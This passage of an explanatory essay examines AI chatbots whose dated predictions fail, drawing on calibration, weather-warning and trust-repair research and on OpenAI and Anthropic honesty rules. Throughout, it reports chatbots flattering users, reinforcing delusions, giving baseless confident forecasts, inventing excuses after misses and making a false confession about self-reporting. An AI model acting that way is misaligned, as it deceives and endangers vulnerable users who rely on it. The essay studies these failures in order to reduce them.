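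*The Dynamics of Delusion*, which uses almost the same logs, helps explain why Solara could return so soon after the apology. In its statistical model, a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest average influence on whether it endorsed a delusion again. The effect of one such message halved after about two and a half of the chatbot's turns, and the effects of repeated messages added up. A single honest reply in a long conversation therefore competes with the combined influence of many earlier messages. The model measures which messages tend to follow which, but it can't prove that one caused another.

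*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 589 conversation histories taken from 18 users' transcripts and found that they still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

None of these projects measured what happens after a prediction fails. Moore and colleagues used 28 labels, including one for chatbot messages that dismiss contrary evidence, but none for failed predictions. Researchers could add a label for them and go through the same logs again.

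### The people missing from these accounts

Small, Brooks and the four others in the table all told their stories after they had stopped believing. People who still believe are hard to find, because someone who trusts the oracle after three failed dates has no reason to join a support group or tell a reporter about being deceived. Among prophetic groups, by contrast, survivorship bias hides the ones that collapsed.

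The same bias would hide proselytizing. A user who responded to a failed prediction by recruiting harder would still be a believer, and so would be unlikely to appear in these accounts of former believers. None of the known cases shows the response Festinger described, but if it had occurred, these accounts would probably not include it.

Relatives report some of the missing cases. Dex's marriage ended after his wife began using ChatGPT to communicate with spirits, and another member of the Human Line joined because of her mother's close relationship with a chatbot. The Missouri man who drove into the storm can't give his own account.

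In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) compared 95 reports that users sent to the Human Line with 90 sent by people close to a user. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. Loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. Those cases may have been more severe, or the users may have been unable to see the problem in themselves.

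Eight of the 185 reports described recovery, and 30 described ongoing symptoms. Most mentioned neither, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as recovery, so these numbers can't give a recovery rate. They suggest that the clear endings in news stories are not typical of the reports that reach the Human Line.

No study yet seems to have followed a whole AI-centred group through the failure of a dated prediction. Researchers would need to find a group that had predicted an event for a specific day, and record its members' beliefs beforehand. They could then count recruitment attempts more precisely than anyone did in Chicago, because forum posts and exported ChatGPT conversations include a timestamp for each message.

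## How displays of confidence and track records change the response to a miss

On the evening of Micky Small's first appointment, ChatGPT told her it was "absolutely sure" that her soulmate would come. It could instead have given a probability and shown how often its earlier predictions at that level of confidence had come true. A part of an interface that shows either kind of information is a calibration display. In experiments, these displays change how much people rely on a source, though not always for the better. Nobody seems to have tested them on committed believers.

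### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 forecasts at 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 10 fail. If 25 fail, it is overconfident, because it was right only 75% of the time. The calibrated chatbot would have a lower, and therefore better, Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

| | 10 of 100 fail | 25 of 100 fail |
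|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that come true | 90 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.90 | 75 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.75 |
| Forecasts that fail | 10 × (0.9 − 0)² = 8.10 | 25 × (0.9 − 0)² = 20.25 |
| Brier score (total ÷ 100) | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the overconfident chatbot. If the chatbot had stated 75% each time, it would have scored 0.19 with the same 25 failures.

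A source can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella.

It takes many forecasts to tell a calibrated source from an overconfident one. In ten independent forecasts, the overconfident chatbot would have two or fewer failures about half the time, a result that would also be normal for a calibrated one. In 100, a calibrated chatbot would have 18 or more failures only 1% of the time, and the overconfident one would have fewer than 18 about 4% of the time.

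### Weather forecasts with and without probabilities

Weather forecasts are a good test case because people find out the next day whether each one was right. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had 304 students manage a road maintenance company for 120 winter days in a computer game. Each day they either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing.

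All the students saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the chance of frost, given as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Others got advice on whether to salt, and a control group saw only the temperature forecast. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other.

Among students who began the game with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw the chance of frost made better decisions than the control group. They also trusted the forecasts more, at 2.6 to 2.8 on a five-point scale compared with 2.1. When the errors doubled, everyone's decisions got worse, but less so for students who saw the chance of frost. Trust fell too. The probabilities raised trust overall but made no significant difference to how far it fell. In the discussion, LeClerc credits the probabilities with softening the loss of trust, but the statistical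 test doesn't support this.

Students who began with the less accurate forecasts got no measurable benefit from the probabilities. When the accurate forecasts came, these students rated their trust at 2.4, compared with 2.9 among students who had seen the accurate ones first. In Herold's experiment on AI and human forecasters, early failures did about as much damage as late ones, but participants saw each record all at once. People who live through a run of failures may take longer to recover from it than people who read about one.

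The advice in LeClerc's game was the best possible, but students who got it did no better than those who saw only the temperature. One reason may be that good advice often looks wrong afterwards. Salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of frost was above one in six (1,000 ÷ 6,000), so on most days when the advice was to salt, no frost came. When a chatbot recommends a precaution without giving a probability and nothing happens, the user likewise can't tell whether the precaution was sensible or the forecast was bad.

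### False alarms and the cry wolf effect

Forecasters worry about a *cry wolf effect*, in which people ignore warnings after too many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with another road-salting game. A computer aid advised players when to salt, and the researchers varied how high the chance of frost had to be before it did so. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%. LeClerc reports these results for the players who received advice:

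| Chance of frost needed for advice to salt | False alarms, as a share of such advice | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.8 |

Players reported more trust in aids that gave fewer false alarms, even though the aid with the fewest missed most of the freezing nights. That aid's advice had no measurable influence on what players did, so their stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve trust, compliance or decisions. Adding the chance of frost to the advice improved all three, though trust rose only slightly.

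Evidence from real warnings is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. When asked how common false alarms were in their area, 65% of residents answered 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). In most of these areas, over half of warnings were false alarms. The actual share in a county did not predict its residents' estimates, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

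In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took protective action. They also summarise an earlier analysis, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for storm strength and warning length. False alarms may therefore make people less careful, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

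The surveys more consistently find that people don't count misses accurately. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may have led them to overlook false alarms, or they may have trusted the forecasters because they had noticed few. If AI users are similar, someone who says a chatbot has never been wrong may sincerely believe it but be badly mistaken.

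Some false alarms are too disruptive to overlook. In the town of Carnation, where a siren had repeatedly gone off without cause, a resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. Checking is a reasonable response to an unreliable oracle, but it could be fatal if people have only minutes to escape.

### Confidence in AI answers

Chatbots can express doubt in words as well as numbers. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

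The researchers had attached these hedges to both right and wrong answers, so people could not use them to tell which answers to reject. The hedges probably worked by making people think harder or check more. Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on real users.

Hedges should help more if they appear when the model is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct. People saw only the model's explanation. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about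 60% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the responses whose wording ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at judging the model's accuracy in those cases, but they did not answer more questions correctly, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Users of an AI oracle often have the same problem, although someone who knows that a forecast is doubtful can at least avoid making a major decision because of it, such as giving up a flat.

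These models are now several generations old, and neither experiment tracked people's trust from one failure to the next. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) did so with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

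In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and was less confident when it was wrong. Participants' bets rose over time despite the wrong answers. Another group saw the same kind of AI, but after the first ten questions it gave five confident wrong answers in a row. Their bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and did not fully recover over the remaining 45 questions. Five correct answers with low confidence lowered bets less. In a follow-up, a single confident error had no statistically significant effect.

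This is good evidence that people forgive a wrong answer more easily when it came with a low confidence score. However, participants were betting on their own ability to interpret the scores, so lower bets show that they had lost trust in the scores, but not necessarily that they thought the AI's answers had become less accurate.

More detailed displays of confidence aren't always better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions, half of them wrong. Highlighting individual words with high model uncertainty made people agree with the AI more. A single score for the whole answer did not increase agreement, and made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step of the reasoning also made people less confident, but led them to do fewer web searches and check fewer links. None of the displays reliably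 improved accuracy. The step-by-step scores seem to have replaced independent checking, which could lead people to treat a chatbot more like an oracle.

### How accurate models' stated confidence is

A confidence score is useful only if it is roughly right, and chatbots have a poor record of matching confidence to accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, on average, 47% of models' confident answers were wrong. It also found that people who rate texts for training models are biased against expressions of uncertainty, which may teach models to sound sure.

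*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested eight models, including four that reason before answering. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Its stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A chatbot's stated confidence of 90% may therefore indicate how firmly it will stick to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

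Asking a chatbot to reconsider may not help much, since models tend to be overconfident in what they have just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the same answer as the model's own or as the user's. Measured confidence also depends on the method used. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that the confidence models express in words persistently differs from their internal probabilities, and that models do worse in other languages than in English.

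These studies mostly use questions with known answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects, and its tests leave out subjective advice and claims whose truth changes over time, which make up much of what people ask an AI oracle. On real forecasts, the older models that Spiro tested tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

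The best forecasting systems score much better, but their headline scores don't show how well calibrated they are. A ForecastBench score of 68.8 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, which reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

A company can adjust a model's stated probabilities before showing them to users. If only 75% of a chatbot's 90% forecasts have come true, the interface could show 75% instead. This correction would stop working if an update changed the model's calibration, so the company would have to keep checking new forecasts.

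### When a probability becomes an excuse

A flat prediction with a date is easy to refute, but someone who gave an event a 70% chance can always point out afterwards that this left a 30% chance that it wouldn't happen. That excuse works after any single miss, however bad the forecaster is, so a believer could use it to defend an oracle indefinitely.

The excuse becomes weaker over a long run of forecasts. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an oracle's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and thinks that otherwise the oracle is no better than a coin flip. Suppose also that it really is no better, and half of its forecasts fail. By Bayes' rule, the user should be 79% sure of the oracle after ten forecasts with five failures, and only 10% sure after 50 forecasts with 25 failures. If the oracle had stated 90% each time, five failures in ten would have lowered the user's confidence to 5%.

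Understating confidence to avoid blame also worsens a forecaster's Brier score. If 90% of an oracle's forecasts come true but it gives each one only a 60% chance, it scores 0.18 instead of the 0.09 it would have scored by stating 90%. The score is useful in a public record because a forecaster can't expect to improve it by stating a probability other than the one it holds.

Probabilities may also help before a forecast fails. A woman who hears that a job has a 60% chance of coming through has less reason to give up her flat than one who hears that it is certain. If she keeps it and the job doesn't come, dissonance theory gives less reason to expect her belief to grow stronger, because she has no large sacrifice to justify and the miss does not clearly refute the forecast. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI users, but the road-salting games suggest that ordinary people can adjust their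 actions to a stated probability.

### What a fair track record needs

A record is only useful against the excuse if nobody can rewrite the record after the event, so each forecast needs a time stamp and resolution criteria fixed in advance. Under those rules, Neal Chase's forecast of a nuclear explosion in New York would have counted as a miss the day after the predicted date, whatever he later claimed about the World Trade Center bombing. Likewise, after Micky Small found no bench at the nature reserve, moving the meeting to a beach would have counted as a new forecast, not a correction.

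The US National Weather Service already uses such criteria. It counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The public uses looser definitions. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 35% of people described a false alarm as a warning issued without good reason, which would exclude a reasonable warning that no tornado followed. About 2% denied that false alarms exist.

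The Weather Service example also shows that keeping a record isn't enough. The agency calculates its false alarm ratio, but Trainor and colleagues note that it doesn't tell people when a warning turned out to be false, or actively publicise its yearly averages. People form their own impressions instead, and these were far too favourable. A chatbot company would need to show its misses in the same place as its hits, and just as plainly.

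The record should also separate different kinds of forecasts. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 forecasts with 90% confidence, of which 90 are easy ones about train times and ten are about relationships. If all the train forecasts come true and half of the relationship forecasts fail, the chatbot has been right 95% of the time. A user asking about a marriage needs to see that five of the ten relationship forecasts failed.

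Personal predictions are the hardest to include in a track record. "You will be happier if you leave" has no obvious test, although the user could agree to rate their happiness on a set date and compare it with a rating made today. A user who believes in the oracle might rate generously, though. Few people receive enough important predictions to judge an oracle from their own experience, so a company would also have to combine results from many users, with their consent.

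### The closest test of a track record

Forecasting tournaments routinely publish records of this kind, but nobody seems to have tested how they affect chatbot users after a miss. The closest experiments are in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In each of two experiments, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

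In the first experiment, participants had to judge for themselves whether the AI's confidence scores were accurate. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. As a group, people with the overconfident AI followed wrong suggestions more often than people with the calibrated AI. The overconfident AI improved its users' accuracy by only 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI.

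In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed whether each practice answer was right and summarised the AI's performance at the end of the round. This time 74% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. But this group trusted its suggestions less than the corresponding group in the first experiment, although it was right just as often, and rejected more of its correct suggestions, so the information did not significantly improve their results. When the AI was well calibrated, the same information made no significant difference to trust.

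The sensible response to the overconfident AI was to subtract about ten points from its confidence scores and keep using it. Many people instead became suspicious of the AI as a whole, much as Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model that still outperformed them. Correcting the displayed score might work better than showing an inflated one with a warning.

The experiment is a limited test of track records. It combined three kinds of help, so it can't show which one mattered, and its practice round was much shorter than a record of several hundred forecasts. The photos also had definite answers, and nobody had made sacrifices because of an earlier suggestion.

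### Whether committed believers would read the record

People who already trust an oracle have little reason to look up its failures. In the Rutgers data, ChatGPT users rarely asked for evidence. Micky Small reread her conversations only after she stopped believing, and Allan Brooks asked Gemini for the odds against his discovery only once he began to doubt it. A track record on a separate web page would probably attract people who were curious or already had doubts.

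The display would reach more people if it appeared in the same reply as the forecast, before anyone had acted on it, but believers could still dismiss it. After living through Jensen's failed dates, members of his sect stopped building shelters but kept their faith in him. If AI believers responded in the same way, a visible record would limit what they risked on each forecast more than it would change their opinion of the oracle. That would still help, because much of the harm comes from the sacrifices believers make.

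A good record made the students in Jones's experiments more willing to believe a model that was wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also cautions that people may trust a precise number too much even when a system is well calibrated overall.

Other users' results may persuade some believers more than their own history does. James, for example, stopped believing that ChatGPT was alive after reading about Brooks. A record showing that a chatbot had promised soulmates to hundreds of people, and that almost none had appeared, would give the user the same kind of evidence before they set out for the beach. It would have much less effect on someone who believed the chatbot had chosen them alone, because they could dismiss other people's failures.

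## What an honest model should say before and after a failed prediction

Believers who ignore a track record may still ask the chatbot why its prediction failed. Dorothy Martin's group waited nearly five hours after midnight for the Christmas message, a single explanation that had to satisfy everyone in the room. A chatbot can write a different explanation for each user in seconds, based on what that user has told it about their hopes and history. If the user rejects one, it can offer another. Suppose each explanation has a 30% chance of convincing the user, regardless of the others. There is then an 83% chance that at least one of the first five will convince them, even if all five are false.

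### Why chatbots produce excuses

Companies train chatbots partly by rating their responses and making the higher-rated kinds more likely. Some of the ratings reflect what people like, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research finding that people prefer responses that agree with them. A disappointed user often wants to hear that what was promised will still happen, so an excuse will probably please them more than an admission of error.

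OpenAI made this problem worse in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update, which finished reaching users on 25 April, had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users went well, perhaps because those users enjoyed the flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

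Micky Small waited on the beach that same Sunday evening, and NPR reports that she was using GPT-4o. The update can't explain her whole case, because the talk of past lives had begun weeks earlier and the chatbot led her to the bookstore almost four weeks after the rollback. Allan Brooks's conversation about pi also began after the rollback, so the ordinary version was evidently sycophantic enough to mislead people.

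In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This matters for predictions because a user may give one a thumbs-up on Monday and find out on Friday that it was false. Training on Monday's rating alone rewards the prediction whether or not it comes true.

Role-play is another cause. A language model continues the text in its context, so after weeks of writing as a spirit guide, it is likely to keep doing so. A spirit guide in a story would give a reason for the soulmate's delay. This fits the chat logs in which a chatbot's earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence on whether it endorsed a delusion again.

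The model may also be unable to see what it predicted. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts remain. If a user asks why the soulmate didn't come, a model that can't see the original prediction has only the user's account of it, and can easily write an answer that assumes the soulmate exists. Saved memories may not help. OpenAI found that they made sycophancy worse in some cases, and a saved note that the user is about to meet her soulmate would carry the false belief into every new chat.

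These causes mostly explain what happens after a miss. The confident prediction beforehand may come more from how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing, as a school exam does when a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A guess with a 1% chance of being right would earn 0.01 points on average without the penalty and lose 2.96 with it.

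Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because adding a few new tests for honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters' preference for confident answers may add to the problem. Standard tests don't include questions about when someone will meet a soulmate, so the argument holds only if models that learn to guess on tests also guess about people's private lives. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

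### How often models give in to users

In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Chandra and colleagues cite this work for their rough estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic. That estimate is too high as a measure of harm, because most of the changes in Fanous's tests corrected wrong answers. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases.

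Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 on questions about personal behaviour, which are closer to what people ask an AI oracle. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human respondents did. In experiments, volunteers rated the flattering responses as better and trusted the flattering model more. A company that measures success by users' trust could therefore make its model more sycophantic without noticing.

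Training models to sound warmer may also make them less accurate. When Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models this way in 2025, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on several tasks. The warmer models were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user sounded sad, as someone is likely to when a promised event has just failed to happen.

These models are at least a year old. Newer ones have improved on some measures, but *DelusionEval* still found behaviour typical of delusional spirals when it tested current chatbots in 2026.

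### Whether users can see through it

Users who know that chatbots flatter people may still believe a chatbot's excuses. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on. Other studies they cite found that some people become sceptical when they notice flattery, while others accept or even welcome it.

Their simulation of an ideal reasoner shows how a false belief can reinforce itself. The more the user believes a claim, the more likely they are to state it, and a sycophantic chatbot's support makes them even more likely to repeat it. To check that this loop was responsible, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random. That chatbot also misled some users, but significantly fewer.

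Moderate sycophancy was the most dangerous for simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Their risk was clearly above the baseline when the chatbot flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies, but it fell at higher rates because constant flattery is easy to recognise.

Warned users had more trouble with a chatbot that told only the truth but chose which truths to tell, because it could often find true evidence for a false claim. In the model, the chatbot finds two pieces of evidence per round, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. If it reports one at random, that evidence supports the false claim 40% of the time. If it looks for evidence to support a user who has stated the false claim, it finds some 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). After a failed prediction, a chatbot could mislead users in the same way by listing only its past successes, even if every item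 on the list were true.

In the simulation, all evidence comes through the chatbot, but users of an AI oracle can see for themselves when a dated promise fails. Someone waiting on a beach, for example, can see that nobody has come. She loses much of that advantage if she then asks the chatbot what that means.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec forbids white lies, and one of its examples involves a prediction about a relationship. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model breaks the rule if it says it is sure she will as long as he is truly sorry. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't predict her response and to offer help with rebuilding trust.

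The same edition bans flattery and says a user's opinion should not change the facts in an answer. It tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer.

The rule against lying also forbids leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding. So the model must admit when it had no basis for a forecast, since a user deciding whether to wait for a new date would probably decide differently if she knew the old one was baseless.

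Two features of the document weaken its protection of users of an AI oracle. Under its rules, models should not give percentages unless asked. "I think the job will come through" could mean 60% or 90%, so nobody can check how well calibrated such statements are. The rule on uncertainty is also only a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override without anyone saying so. For example, a model might treat a long role-play as permission to stop hedging.

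The rule against lying is stronger, because only an explicit instruction can override it. It should therefore apply when a user steps outside the story and asks whether any of it is real, as Small did repeatedly. OpenAI also gives a model's earlier messages no authority over its later ones, so a model doesn't have to defend a promise it made in character.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new edition clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant when a user asks why her soulmate is late, because the question assumes the soulmate exists. The notes mention no change to the rules on lying or flattery.

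*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets similar standards for Anthropic's models. Claude should be calibrated in its confidence and should not flatter people or tell white lies. It also should not create false impressions by selecting true facts, which would rule out the misleading list of past successes. When it makes a mistake, it should take responsibility without excessive self-reproach. The honesty rules apply to sincere statements, not to role-play the user has set up, so Claude still has to recognise when a user has stopped treating a story as fiction.

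Both companies say that their models do not always behave as these documents intend. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering all the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They attribute some of the improvement to rule changes made after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, which may have raised its own score, although people checked the grading criteria.

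These scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle a failed prediction. The prompts were short and mostly simple, whereas Small's chatbot had been role-playing for weeks. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations. It would be useful to include one in which the model has already promised something for a certain day and the user returns the day after.

### What to say before the date

An honest model should first consider whether it has any basis for a forecast. It may have one for an election or a football match, but it has none for the day a stranger will appear on a beach, and it should say that it doesn't know. Models can recognise some of these cases. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

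If a model has evidence for a probability, it can give the probability and explain the evidence. It might tell the woman hoping for a job in another city that about six in ten applicants who reach the final interview get an offer, if it has a source for that figure, and that it has no information about this employer. It could then advise her to keep her flat until she has a signed contract.

The model can also state in advance what would count as a failure: "If you have no offer by 1 June, this forecast was wrong." The user can then check any later excuse against that statement. She may still accept one, since most of Jensen's followers in Missoula kept their faith in him even though he had failed a test he had set himself.

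### Experiments on restoring trust

In a 2004 study of how people can regain trust after a mistake, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed volunteers a job interview in which an accountant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the alleged cause was poor knowledge of tax law, but a denial worked better when the alleged cause was dishonesty. Apologising also worked better when later evidence showed that the candidate was guilty. In a 2007 follow-up, candidates who neither admitted nor denied the accusation did about as badly as those who gave the less effective answer.

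A chatbot's failed prediction could look like an honest error or a deception, since Jones's students could hardly tell the two apart. Denial should be a poor strategy for a chatbot either way, because the user can often scroll up and find the prediction. A chatbot that changes the subject without mentioning the failure would come closest to staying silent.

Experiments with robots are a little closer to the AI case. In 2015, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology or a promise to do better had no reliable effect immediately after the mistake, but it restored trust when the robot gave it later, while asking people to follow it again. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake,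 explained it or promised to improve. None fully restored trust, and denial was the least effective.

The evacuation result is worrying for users of an AI oracle because it suggests that an apology is most persuasive when it comes with a new request for trust, even though the apology is no evidence that the new prediction is any better. For example, an oracle might say, "I'm sorry about the beach, but she will be at the bookstore."

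Restoring trust is therefore the wrong goal unless the source deserves it. In the earlier examples, one miss should lower the user's confidence from 90% to 64%, and an apology that the chatbot would give after any miss should not change that figure. A response that raised confidence back to 90% would count as a success in a trust-repair experiment, but it would leave the user overconfident. An explanation can justify restoring some trust if the user can check it. For example, a weather service that finds a broken sensor, replaces it and publishes its results from then on gives people a reason to rely on it again.

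None of these experiments involved people who had reorganised their lives around a chatbot's promise. To study whether trust is deserved, researchers would need to compare, for each kind of response, how much people rely on the next forecast with how accurate the source is.

### Three replies to a failed promise

Suppose instead that the chatbot carelessly told the woman the job would come through by 1 June, and she gave up her flat. On 2 June she returns and asks what happened.

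| Reply | Example | What happens to the forecast | What she learns about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | "They've delayed the decision. You'll hear by 15 June." | It survives with a new date | Nothing, because the chatbot could write this after any miss |
| Bare apology | "I'm so sorry. I let you down." | She may still think the job is coming | Something went wrong, but she doesn't know what |
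| Full correction | "I told you the job would come through by 1 June. That was wrong. I knew nothing about the employer's decision, so I had no basis for a date, and I can't give you a new one." | The chatbot withdraws it | It can't predict this employer's decision |

The excuse is the most harmful, because she may turn down other work while she waits. The bare apology is honest but incomplete, and it leaves room for an excuse in the next message, as Small found on the first evening. After the second failure her chatbot wrote, "Maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you." The chatbot admitted a wrong but kept up the drama, and it didn't explain that it had never had any information about a soulmate.

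Each part of the full correction prevents a particular misunderstanding. Restating the forecast keeps the model and the user from changing it later. Calling it wrong rules out the claim that the job has come "in another sense". Admitting that the forecast had no basis warns her not to rely on similar promises, and leaving out a new date gives her nothing more to wait for. If the model can't see the earlier conversation, it should say so and ask her to paste the message, because otherwise it would be admitting to an error it can't check.

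The explanation should also include only what the model can know, such as that it has no access to the employer's decisions. A claim that the model made the promise to please her is probably a guess about its own workings. Brooks's chatbot produced a false confession of this kind when it claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI.

The same wording would be wrong for a good forecast that failed. If a calibrated system gave a 90% chance of a dry Saturday and it rained, the system still had a basis for its forecast. It should say that about one such forecast in ten can be expected to fail, and show how often its 90% forecasts have come true. An abject apology could lead people to abandon a source that is better than their own judgement, as participants did in Dietvorst's experiments.

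The correction also leaves the user's wider beliefs alone. A chatbot can withdraw its promise of a soulmate without arguing about past lives.

### The risk to a distressed user

The full correction may hurt. NPR reports that Small sat in her car sobbing after the chatbot admitted that its promise was not true. She had also just waited in the cold for someone who never came, so it is hard to tell how much of her distress came from the admission. The excuse that followed may have comforted her that night, but it led to four more weeks of hope and a second disappointment. One case can't show whether a full correction or an excuse is safer in general, and nobody seems to have compared the two in people at risk.

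A model can be kind without being misleading. Under OpenAI's guidance on delusions and mania, added in October 2025, models should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false ideas. The model could begin its reply to the woman by acknowledging that she has lost her home over this, and end by asking whether she has somewhere to stay and someone to call. If she mentions suicide, her immediate safety comes first and a detailed account of the error can wait. Even then, a new promise would be dangerous, because her safety might come to depend on it coming true.

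Some users will reject the correction. A believer could decide that the company has silenced the real persona, or that the flat tone is a test. The model can't prevent this, but it can avoid suggesting either idea. It can also suggest a check that doesn't require trusting the model. If she asks for the date of the offer in several new chats, without mentioning the original chat, she will probably get different dates or none, as one would expect if the first date was invented.

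### Whether candour wins more deference

A chatbot that admits its mistakes may seem so honest that users trust its next prediction more. This can be reasonable. Suppose that after a miss, a user is 64% sure the oracle is reliable, and thinks a reliable oracle would admit the error 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an admission should raise her confidence to 84%, almost undoing the effect of the miss.

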